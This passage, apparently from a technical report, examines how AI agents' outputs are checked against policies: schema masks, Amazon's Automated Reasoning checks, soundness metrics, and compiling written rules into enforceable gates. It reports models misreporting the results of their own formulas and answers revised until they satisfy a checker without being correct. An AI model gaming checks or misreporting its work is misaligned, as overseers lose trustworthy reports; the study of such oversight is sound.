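The two 2026 studies also score free generation differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Lee and colleagues searched badly formatted output for the answer and gave credit if it was right, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not extract it. The stricter scoring suits tool calls, because a malformed call cannot run. But it can hide cases where a mask turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In an example from Geng and colleagues, a model is about to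 write the correct answer, "89,000", which the program could not read. Because the mask forbids commas, the model continues with zeros and produces 890000, which the program can read but which is wrong.

### When the agent should not call a tool

A schema that lists tool names restricts what the agent can do, as well as how it writes its answer. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) tested whether small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) still decline to call a tool when none fits. Each question offered ten tool names plus "None". Lee gave each model the same prompt under three conditions: free generation, generation that stopped after one line, and one line restricted to the list.

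For the smallest model in English, adding the list to the one-line limit raised correct tool choices from 16.5% to 43% but lowered correct refusals from 59% to 35.5%. Compared with free generation, the list and line limit together clearly reduced correct refusals in four of the six model-language combinations, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none, even though "None" was always on the list. The harm to individual answers started to grow only where the mask removed more than about half of the model's probability, which suggests that masking is safest when the model already gives most of its probability to output the schema permits.

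A downstream gate may not catch these errors. If a consumer asks a legal question and the agent responds by scheduling a phone call to her at 2 p.m., the action is well formed and breaks no rules on calling hours or frequency.

Masks can also block tool calls that the agent needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces a fault in a production system where several models stopped using tools. The developers had set a schema for the agent's final answer, and the engine applied it from the first token. This blocked the tokens that begin a tool call, so an agent with this fault would not be able to look up the consumer's record before answering.

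### A valid record with the wrong time zone

Suppose that, on a Thursday in July, the agent writes this call to the consumer with the Eastern area code and the Californian address:

```
{
  "tool": "place_call",
  "consumer_id": "C-1041",
  "time": "10:30",
  "time_zone": "America/New_York"
}
```

Every field is present, the tool exists and the time zone is on the list. The record would still pass if the schema also required a time between 08:00 and 21:00. But the Cedar rule denied this call, because 10:30 a.m. in New York is 7:30 a.m. at the consumer's address.

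A grammar can guarantee that a call is well formed and that certain values come from a closed list, provided that the engine enforces the whole schema and the model finishes its output. It can also ensure that the rules a model writes parse as Cedar and use only predicates from a fixed list. It can't ensure that an argument is true or that a purpose is lawful. For example, the same record could schedule a reminder that the consumer asked for or the latest in a series of phone calls meant to wear her down.

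Chavan measured this gap in a modest test of five small models on 14 tasks, with one run per setting. Masks raised the share of outputs that fitted their schemas from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for every model. They also corrected some content, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. But when one task required a web search and then an email, the smallest model only ever requested the search, which passed because the schema accepted a single call. Another model requested both and received full marks, even though its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

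The surrounding program can close the time-zone gap by looking up the consumer's address first and generating a schema whose only permitted time zone is `America/Los_Angeles`. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the address record. The mask may still change the intended call time. If the model has already written "10:30" as a New York time, the agent will schedule the call for 10:30 in California.

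### Enforcing meaning while the model writes

Some researchers put the rule into the decoder. *ChopChop* (2025) describes a framework for program code in which the constraint is a test on the parsed program instead of its text. After each token, the engine checks whether any program that the unfinished text could still become would pass the test, and rejects the token if none would. The framework is sound if the test on finished programs is sound, which means that it never completes a forbidden output. It is complete if the check on unfinished text is also complete, which means that it never blocks a beginning that could still lead to a permitted output. For a compliance rule, an unsound framework could miss violations, and an incomplete one could block permitted outputs.

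Checking unfinished text is the hard part because, as *Projectional Decoding* (2026) points out, the engine has to reason about everything the model has not yet written. *AGDecode* (2026) describes semantic methods as much more complex and slower than grammars. Existing systems mostly enforce properties of code, such as using a number only where the programming language expects one. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies what happens when the language the mask enforces differs from the one the task requires. When the two languages matched, masks helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. The same mismatch arises when encoded rules differ from the policy document.

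A calling-hours mask could also change the agent's call, whereas a gate would refuse it and give the agent the reason. If the engine had the consumer's California address, it could block the New York time zone for a 10:30 call, because 10:30 in New York is 7:30 in California, which is too early to call her. It would still allow Chicago, because 10:30 there is 8:30 in California. The model might then write `America/Chicago` and place a legal call at a time that neither the agent nor the consumer had chosen.

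## Experiments on checking answers against a formal policy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) tests the claims in a chatbot's finished answer, not the answer's format. It translates the answer into logic and compares it with rules taken from a policy document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how ARc works and how it performed in tests. Nearly all the researchers work at AWS, which has sold the product since August 2025.

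### Building the policy model

The first stage happens once, before any customer asks a question:

1. A program splits the policy document into passages.
2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that it can express as rules, and writes them in SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. It also declares a variable for each concept, with a description in English. If the result is malformed, the program returns the error to the model for repair.
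3. The program merges the passages. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so it compares the variables' meanings numerically and combines those that are close. It renames variables that share a name but not a meaning.
4. People can then vet the result, which is called the policy model.

Here are two rules from the paper's example, a park's admission policy:

```
(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))
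(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)
```

Operators come before their arguments, and `=>` means "if … then". The first rule sets the low-season fee at 75% of the base fee. Under the second, a visitor can pay at most half of the discounted fee with credits.

Vetting can be a lot of work, since a single 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. ARc helps by using the solver to find rules that contradict each other, and by displaying each rule in English sentences built from templates. The solver can also generate situations that the rules allow, and a person can judge whether they should be possible. No language model translates these situations, so if one shouldn't be possible, the fault is in the rules.

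### From an answer to a verdict

At runtime, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. Suppose an employee says she works full time and joined 18 months ago, and asks about parental leave. The chatbot replies that she is eligible. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the premises as `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the conclusion as `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.

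The solver then compares the translations. If there are k of them, the confidence in a pair (P, C) is:

```
conf(P, C) = (number of translations T with T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P) / k
```

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies" and ⊭ means "does not imply". Two translations can therefore agree even if they are worded differently. For example, "more than 12 months" and "at least 13 months" agree when the number of months is whole. The second condition excludes any translation that makes P impossible, because a contradiction implies everything. By default, all three translations must agree.

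Finally, the solver tests the claim against the policy model, M. Suppose that M makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for parental leave, and nobody else. The solver can return four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | "You work both full time and part time, so you are eligible." |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | "You work full time and joined 3 months ago, so you are eligible." |
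| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | "You work full time and joined 18 months ago, so you are eligible." |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P implies neither C nor ¬C | "You joined 18 months ago, so you are eligible." |

Impossible takes precedence because contradictory premises would make the same answer both valid and invalid. ARc has three other results for claims that never reach this test. It returns TranslationAmbiguous when the confidence is below the threshold, NoTranslations when the policy model has no variables for the text, and TooComplex when the text or its translation is too long.

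The words "and nobody else" affect the result in this example. People usually read "employees with over a year's service get parental leave" as excluding everyone else, but logically, others could get it too. Without a rule that excludes them, the result for the employee who joined 3 months ago would be Satisfiable instead of Invalid.

If an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict becomes the overall result. ARc does not test text that has no matching variable in the policy model. In AWS's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. ARc might return Valid if the policy model has no variable for whether the note is fake, although it should list that part of the text as untranslated.

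The solver also accepts the premises without checking whether they are true. *The Secret to Achieving 99% Accuracy in Generative AI* (2025), by YOU, an infrastructure architect at KINTO Technologies, describes a trial of ARc on a medical document. The system had turned the document's illustration of a certain kind of patient into a rule that such patients are at high risk of returning to hospital. YOU asked about a patient who needed caution with medication, and the test answer put him at high risk because he had the characteristics described in the guidance. ARc returned Valid, although the question mentioned only the medication. A chatbot that invents a fact and reasons correctly from it could pass the same way.

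According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, ARc only returns verdicts and feedback, and the customer's application controls whether the answer is sent.

### The park-admission example

The park charges $50, or 25% less in the low season. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but anyone who uses a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also buy credits in blocks of five, at $0.60 each, and use each one as $1 towards up to half of the admission. Using credits limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

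A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash, plus $9 for the credits |
| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

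She can get in if she buys 15 credits. ARc returned Satisfiable, with one scenario in which she buys credits and gets in and another in which she doesn't buy them and can't get in. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both labeled the chatbot's answer valid, on the assumption that credits could not help because using them reduces the discount.

Invalid would arguably be a better verdict, since the visitor asked whether she *can* get in. But the part of SMT-LIB that ARc uses has no quantifiers, so a rule cannot directly express that some number of credits would be enough. The number of credits is just an unknown that could be zero.

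The verdict also depends on how ARc encoded "final expense". ARc applied the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full admission of $38.125 instead, she would need $35.94 with credits, and the chatbot would be right. The solver cannot determine which reading the park meant.

### Results on ConditionalQA-logic

An and colleagues tested ARc on an extended version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with human-labelled answers. Many of the answers are correct only under stated conditions, so the researchers could create wrong answers mechanically. For example, deleting a necessary condition turns a Valid answer into a Satisfiable one. The extended set has 377 valid answers and 186 others. Each method judged every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted ARc's policy models for this test.

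The comparison included language models acting as judges, which read the original policy document. It also included LINC, another system that translates text into logic, and SelfCheckGPT, a method for detecting invented content. The last two rows show what trivial checkers would score.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
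| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARc, 3 of 3 translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% |
| ARc, 2 of 3 agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 50.2% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 37.4% |
| Judge, 3 of 3 votes | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 52.9% |
| Judge, Sonnet 4.5 | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 54.6% |
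| Judge, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 89.2% | 86.3% | 83.8% |
| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | – | 0% | 33.0% |
| Approve everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 100% | 67.0% |

Precision is the share of approved answers that are correct, recall is the share of correct answers that the method approves, and accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. At its strictest setting, ARc rejected 548 wrong answers and 962 correct ones. Only ARc and LINC reached the researchers' target of 99% soundness. LINC failed to produce a translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, and ARc failed to do so in five.

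### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues do not use "soundness" in the logical sense that applies to Cedar's analyser. For them it is a rate:

```
soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)
```

At its strictest, ARc scores 99.4% on this measure (1 − 10/1,689). Because the formula divides by all decisions, every rejection improves the score, and a checker that approves nothing gets 100%. For someone who receives an approved answer, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 10 of 179, or about one in 18.

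The judge with extended thinking was wrong in 49 of its 671 approvals (7.3%). ARc gave so few approvals that its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%, a range that includes the judge's rate. The range would be wider if it accounted for each answer appearing three times.

Most of ARc's lead in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. Keeping a random 179 of the 671 answers this judge approved would leave, on average, 166 correct answers and 13 wrong ones. Soundness would then be 99.2%, which meets the target, and recall would be 14.7%, almost the same as ARc's.

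Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in this test were wrong. If a chatbot gave wrong answers only 10% of the time, with the same mix of errors, the same judge would approve a wrong answer in 0.9% of all cases, giving 99.1% soundness without discarding anything.

An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a checker for withholding approval, so they also use recall. They note that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes that language models make. Their version of the dataset is not public, so outside researchers cannot repeat the test.

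### Amazon's accuracy claim

When AWS released the product, it claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), uses similar words. Neither names a dataset or defines accuracy.

None of the usual measures in the published test matches AWS's 99% claim. At its strictest setting, ARc's accuracy was 42.4%, lower than the 67.0% that a program would get by approving everything. Recall, the most natural measure of "detecting correct responses", was 14.9%. AWS probably meant soundness, the only measure close to 99%. These results do not disprove the claim, because AWS announced it before they were published and may have used different data, perhaps with vetted policies. YOU repeats the 99% figure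 but does not measure accuracy.

### The case for a conservative checker

Low recall is less damaging if rejected answers aren't discarded. An and colleagues intend ARc for chatbots in regulated industries, where the application can send a rejected answer back to the model for revision or to an employee. A chatbot that wrongly promises a 0% interest rate may cost a bank much more than the employee's time would.

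The test results give a rough idea of when ARc is worth using. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 10,000 answers like those in the test, and an employee reviews every answer that the checker rejects:

| Checker | Approved | Wrong answers sent | Answers to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARc, 3 of 3 agree | 1,060 | 59 | 8,940 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 3,973 | 290 | 6,027 |

ARc prevents 231 wrong answers but requires 2,913 more reviews, or about 13 for each wrong answer prevented. ARc is the better choice if preventing a wrong answer is worth more than 13 reviews, which seems likely for loans or medical advice but less likely for a park's opening hours. This comparison assumes that the employees catch the errors, but nearly two-thirds of the answers ARc rejected were correct, and people who see that many false alarms may stop reading carefully.

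A judge could also use the encoded rules without the solver. An earlier version of the paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) under the same title, reports a run on 522 answers with older models. A three-vote judge that read ARc's rules instead of the policy document approved 259 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, while ARc approved 163 correct and 13 wrong. Wrong answers made up 6.5% of the judge's approvals and 7.4% of ARc's. Some of the benefit seems to come from having clear rules, whether a solver or a judge applies them.

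Unlike a judge, the solver identifies the rules behind each verdict, so an auditor can check the reasoning with other software. *Know Your Limits* (2026), which compared models with solvers on legal reasoning, found a similar trade-off. Models reasoning over formal rules were the most accurate but sometimes misread the rules or added assumptions, while the solver was more conservative.

### Whether agreement between translations helps

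Requiring three translations to agree made ARc approve fewer answers, but there is little evidence that it made an approval more trustworthy. In the later run, the requirement reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and correct approvals from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell from 7.8% to 5.6%. In the earlier run, that share rose from 6.2% to 7.4%. Discarding the same number of approvals at random would have removed about 13 wrong ones in the later run, where the requirement removed 17, and 11 in the earlier run, where it removed 9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

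The requirement also doesn't explain most of ARc's low recall, since ARc still rejected 814 of the 1,131 correct answers with a single translation. The main cause must be the encoded rules or the difficulty of expressing an answer in their variables. The three translations also take time, and a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

Agreement can fail because several translations share the same mistake. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied translations that are wrong but still produce the expected verdict. For example, the model might write "less than" instead of "greater than" in a formula that the solver can satisfy either way. Of the 950 translations in their test, 260 were wrong in this way. They measured how often each method would score a random correct translation above a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does looking only at the solver's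 verdict. Agreement among five samples scored 0.863, and a 27-billion-parameter model that they trained to spot such errors scored 0.961. Four of these researchers also worked on the ARc paper, but the agreement method they tested here was not ARc's.

Such errors matter for vetting because ARc's tests compare only the expected verdict with the actual one. In YOU's trial, a generated test about low-risk patients and follow-up calls within 72 hours passed even though no rule connected the two. The expected verdict was Satisfiable, which the solver also returns when the relevant rule is missing.

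Other researchers are trying to improve the translation itself. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* describes a method in which the model writes concrete examples and the solver checks that the translation agrees with them. For the park, one example could be a senior who buys no credits and has exactly $35.75. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of answers and translations. A language model writes both, so the training data may contain translation errors too.

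### Vetting an airline's refund policy

An and colleagues measured the effect of vetting using Ryanair's refund policy and 62 test statements, some taken from the policy and others written by people or a language model. Before vetting, ARc approved 11 of the 44 correct statements and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. After several person-hours of vetting, it approved 20 of the correct statements and none of the wrong ones.

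The researchers report this as 100% soundness, but with only 18 wrong statements, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%. They also used some of the statements during vetting and held out only about a third. Recall improved more, from 25% to 45.5%, but ARc still rejected more than half of the correct statements. Its accuracy after vetting was 61.3%.

Vetting mostly dealt with exceptions and ambiguities. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The first version of the policy model contained both statements as rules without exceptions:

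```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

For a passenger who was denied boarding, the first rule forbids a refund and the second requires one. Together the rules imply that no such passenger can exist, so the solver returns Impossible whether the chatbot answers yes or no. Defeasible logic could give the second rule priority. In ARc, as in Cedar, someone has to write the exception into the first rule's condition. The verdict at least identifies the two conflicting rules.

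Other problems could not be resolved from the policy's text. The policy offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim it. It also leaves open what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. Only the airline can settle these questions, so until it does, anyone encoding the policy has to guess.

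### Whether feedback improves the answers

ARc's feedback identifies what the chatbot needs to correct. In the park example, the two scenarios show that the answer depends on credits. If the chatbot changes its answer to "$35.40 is not enough unless you buy credits", the missing condition becomes a premise and the verdict becomes Valid.

An and colleagues tested repeated revision of answers using vetted policies from six businesses. After three rounds, the share of answers that ARc rated Valid rose from 9% to 46%. Within five rounds, 83.3% of answers first rated Invalid and 68.8% of those first rated Satisfiable became Valid, but only 24.6% of those first rated ambiguous and none of those first rated Impossible did. In many of the ambiguous cases, the problem was in the policy model, for example because two of its variables overlapped in meaning, so rewording the answer could not help.

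These figures show that the answers came to satisfy ARc, not that they were correct. In the earlier run, ARc's feedback raised the number of Valid answers on ConditionalQA-logic from 55 to 123 out of 522. A three-vote judge assessed the revised answers and disagreed with roughly 53 of those 123 Valid results. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the judge, which also rejected most correct answers in the main test.

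Fourteen of the questions offer a clearer test. Human annotators had found that the documents did not answer them, so approving any answer to them is a mistake. After up to ten rounds of revision, in which each method gave feedback on the answers it rejected, ARc approved an answer to one of the 14 questions, the three-vote judge to nine, and a single Sonnet 3.7 judge to all 14.

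## Experiments on translating written rules into code

Every checker described so far depends on a person or a model to translate a policy document into encoded rules. The code must run, the rule must be able to operate, and its meaning must match the text. An encoding of the calling-hours rule with a missing bracket does not run. If the encoding reads the time zone from an argument that the dialler does not have, the code runs but the rule cannot operate, because its condition never gets a value. If it takes the time zone from the area code alone, the rule operates but does not match the meaning of the regulation.

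Running the code exposes the first fault, and comparing the encoded rule with the list of tools exposes the second. Someone has to compare the encoded rule with the written rule to find the third.

### People encode the same text differently

When Witt, Huggins, Governatori and colleagues had people encode the same legislation, the encodings differed. An experiment that scores a model against one person's encoding therefore partly measures whether the model's interpretation of the text happens to match that person's.

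People can disagree about what a rule implies before anyone translates it into a formula. In *Know Your Limits*, two annotators judged whether a claim followed from a passage in a confidentiality agreement, contradicted it, or did neither. They agreed on 81% of the examples. Most of their disagreements were about whether the passage supported the claim by itself or only with an unstated assumption. Suppose a recipient may use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This rules out using it for purposes outside the agreement only if the agreement states why the information was disclosed. The dataset's existing labels followed ordinary legal reading. When the researchers applied strict logic to 400 examples, they changed 89 labels from "follows" or "contradicts" to "neither".

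The confirmation clause in τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, also has two reasonable readings. The airline's agent must get the customer's approval before it changes a booking, but the policy does not specify whether one yes covers several changes announced together. The rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand require a separate yes for each change. If one yes can cover several changes, far fewer of the agent's calls count as violations.

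Their hand-written rules also contained plain mistakes. When they audited 160 calls, they found three violations that their retail rules had missed. One was a refund to a card that was neither the original payment method nor a gift card.

### Code that runs but encodes the wrong rule

*Know Your Limits* measured how often models fail the first standard. Five models translated passages and claims into formal logic, then into Python code for the SMT solver Z3. If the code failed, the model received the error message and had up to three rounds to repair it. After that, the share of examples without valid code ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model.

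Valid code often gave the wrong answer. With Claude's translations, the solver's verdict matched the annotators' label in 74.5% of cases. One cause was invented axioms, which are assumptions the model adds without support in the text. For a clause that required each party to return materials on request, the model's translation added permissions, further duties to return things, and clauses that stayed in force after the contract ended. The researchers had asked the models to write down unstated assumptions, because a solver can use only what is stated. The models did so but could not reliably distinguish necessary assumptions from invented ones. For example, a model translating a debt collector's rules might invent the axiom that anyone who supplies a phone number consents to calls at any hour, which would lift the ban on early calls.

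The researchers also asked each model to report the result of running its own formulas. These reports contradicted the solver's output in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model, so a program has to run the solver instead of relying on the model's report.

Traffic law produced other kinds of error. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, translate 20 rules into Prolog. The rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines. The researchers compared three methods and graded the results by hand:

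| Method | Correct translations |
| --- | --- |
| Rule in ordinary English, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Rule rewritten in a restricted form of English, with the same 19 examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary English, no examples, and a prompt with four stages | 15 of 20 (75%) |

The four-stage prompt makes the model identify who does what and under which conditions, describe the driving scene, map the scene to logic, and then write the result. It correctly translated four rules that the first method got wrong, but mistranslated one that the first method got right. With so few rules, that advantage could be due to chance.

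In a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the first method wrote "and" instead of "or". Another rule forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. All three methods lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. All three also failed on a rule that a pedestrian may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. This rule neither permits nor prohibits any action by a driver.

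The models sometimes turned a vague phrase into a predicate such as `safe_distance` without defining what distance is safe. Zin and colleagues consider such predicates faithful to the text but hard to execute. Somebody still has to decide whether the predicate holds in each case.

Some errors survive an expert's review. In January 2024, Wiles, whose *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in 2026, asked GPT-4 to translate four English statements into a formal logic of obligations. He ran the code and accepted all four translations. While preparing the paper, he found that three of them were wrong:

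- People who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, must leave the room. The code ordered everyone to leave. Three of the four test cases were people who should leave, so the results looked right.
- If a manager is obliged to do something, his secretary must write it in his agenda. The code checked the action but not the person, so anyone could trigger the secretary's duty.
- A satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as zero kilometres away.

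For the second statement, GPT-4 wrote in a comment that one test should produce no obligation because Dave was not a manager. The code produced an obligation anyway, and neither GPT-4 nor Wiles caught the error. A program that compared expected with actual results would have detected it.

This session shows that code can look right to a careful reader and still impose obligations on the wrong people. It can't be used to estimate how often current models make such errors, because it was a single session with a model that is now very old, and Wiles was the only judge.

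### How the NOMOS compiler works

GPT-4 could write any code, but NOMOS, the compiler built by Yu and colleagues, only lets the model fill in a form. Each rule names a predicate, lists the tools it guards, quotes the policy sentence it came from, and has one of two types. A "forbidden" rule blocks its tools while the predicate is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks them until the predicate is true.

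A rule's type determines what happens when a fact is missing. If the gate has no record that the customer confirmed a change, a precondition blocks the change. A forbidden rule lets the call through when a fact it needs is missing, as a Cedar prohibition does when a missing field causes an error. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

The compiler works in four passes:

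1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when [condition]", choosing the condition from a fixed list. Code then derives the rule's type from the condition. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely and sometimes reversed them, so that they blocked the permitted case. The model does this pass five times.
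3. **Resolve.** Code checks every candidate against the list of tools, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. It then merges duplicates and discards candidates that fall short of a majority across the five runs.
4. **Materialize.** Code writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

People have to prepare the list of predicates, which has 34 entries for the three domains in τ²-bench. They also fill in two tables. `Enable` lists the tools that can satisfy each predicate, and `Reads` lists the arguments that each predicate needs.

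### Rules that cannot operate

The model had extracted the login rule as a precondition, "the user is authenticated", for every retail tool. The rule therefore blocked even the two search tools needed to log in, and the third pass repairs it.

Suppose that a rule has predicate p and guards the set of tools T. Two of the checks remove tools from that set:

```
T := T − {t : Reads(p) ≠ ∅ and Reads(p) ∩ Params(t) = ∅}
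T := T − Enable(p)
if T = ∅, reject the rule
```

`Params(t)` is the set of arguments tool t accepts. The first line removes tools that accept none of the arguments the predicate needs. The second removes tools that can satisfy the predicate. For the login rule, the second line removes the two search tools, and every other tool still requires a login.

Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench using a 26-billion-parameter model. The third pass found these structural defects:

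| Defect | Effect if enforced | Airline | Retail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule guards "all tools", and the compiler cannot narrow it down | Blocks tools that the clause does not concern | 11 | 2 |
| Predicate needs an argument that the tool lacks | Blocks the tool permanently | 8 | 1 |
| Confirmation required for tools that only read data | Customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
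| No available tool can satisfy the predicate | Blocks the guarded tools permanently | 5 | 0 |
| Rule guards the tools that satisfy it | Deadlock | 0 | 4 |
| **All structural defects** | | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

No candidate was rejected for naming a tool that does not exist. After merging and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

The 37% and 13% figures are percentages of candidates, and several candidates can share the same mistake. The model read the same clauses five times, so one misreading could produce five defective candidates, and a majority vote cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time. For example, five airline candidates attached a clause about insurance to the tool for changing flights, but that tool lacks the argument the predicate needs.

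To find out what the checks prevent, the researchers froze a new set of candidates and compiled it with and without the checks. Without any checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not operate. Every rule could operate when all the checks were used, but this result is partly guaranteed because the researchers counted a rule as inoperable if it had one of the defects that the checks remove.

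Rules extracted by a stronger model still needed checking. When a hosted frontier model extracted the airline rules, 6 of its 91 candidate rules relied on an argument that was missing. Another rule reached the gate even though it required a login before any of the 14 tools could be used, and the airline benchmark has no login tool. The gate repeats most of the checks when it loads a set of rules, and it dropped this rule.

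### The overdue-bill rule

A rule can pass all these checks and still block the wrong requests. A telephone company's policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". During development by Yu and colleagues, NOMOS translated this clause into a ban on sending a payment request while a bill is overdue. The predicate and the tool both existed, and the rule could operate, but it blocked payment requests in the only situation where the policy allows them.

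A replay test exposed the error. The researchers took recorded calls from an agent that had worked without a gate and passed them through the gate. They then counted how many calls each rule would have refused in the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. The overdue-bill rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, or 95.9%. The test flags a rule for a particular tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to that tool in successful runs.

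The rule also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it blocked none of 44 calls. The researchers judged that part correct, so they propose removing only the payment-request tool from the rule. This stops the false blocks, but nothing then checks that the bill is overdue, as the original clause requires. Enforcing that clause requires the opposite rule, a precondition that an overdue bill exists.

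None of the final airline or retail rules reached the 90% threshold. The confirmation rule came closest, refusing 5 of the 6 new bookings in successful runs. Yu and colleagues attribute most such refusals to agents that made a second change after a single confirmation. Whether those refusals are errors depends on how one reads the confirmation clause.

With a high threshold, the test also accepts a rule that wrongly refuses half of all legitimate requests. The test can't evaluate rules for actions that never appear in a successful run, and it doesn't check for missed violations.

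### What the NOMOS checks cannot establish

The checks in the third pass do not use the policy text, so they cannot show that a rule matches it. For example, the airline policy forbids passengers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them change cabin if they keep the same flights. The agent uses the same tool for both kinds of change. NOMOS produced a rule that blocks this tool for every basic economy booking, and the rule passed every check, although it makes the gate refuse upgrades that the airline permits.

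The hand-written rules contain the same mistake. When the researchers replayed calls that the agent had made without a gate, the compiled rules refused 228 airline calls, and the hand-written rules also refused all 228. The researchers found the false blocks only after another model, given the full policy, flagged some of the refusals as wrong and they checked those against the booking records.

Other errors involve the tools that a rule guards. The compiled retail rules require confirmation for several kinds of change but omit the tool that changes a user's address, so the gate lets the agent change an address without asking. The deadlock check looks at one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that together block everything because each guards the tool that the other needs.

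### Round trips and shared mistakes

Another way to test a translation is to translate it back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. A model turns the rule into logic, describes the formula in English, and turns that description into logic again. An SMT solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. The method does not need a correct formula to compare against, which matters for long statutes that nobody has encoded by hand.

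However, both formulas can be wrong in the same way. Suppose that a model encodes the ban on calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. local time at the consumer's location:

1. The first formula uses the area code: `(=> (or (< areaCodeTime 8) (> areaCodeTime 21)) (not mayCall))`.
2. The English description reads, "The collector may not call before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. in the time zone of the consumer's area code."
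3. The second formula is `(=> mayCall (and (>= areaCodeTime 8) (<= areaCodeTime 21)))`.
4. The solver looks for a case in which the formulas differ. None exists, so it reports that they are equivalent.

The first step's error survived because the second and third steps made no mistakes. Neither of them uses the regulation, so when both translate accurately, they reproduce whatever the first step wrote. If the formulas differ, the second or third step must have introduced an error.

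A round trip can still provide indirect evidence about the first formula. If a text is hard to encode the first time, it will probably be hard to encode again. The model may also describe what a garbled formula was probably meant to express, and the second formula will then differ from the first.

When the formulas differed, the researchers had a model decide which step went wrong, repair that step, and redo the later ones, for up to three rounds. They compared this with starting again from the original rule. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent:

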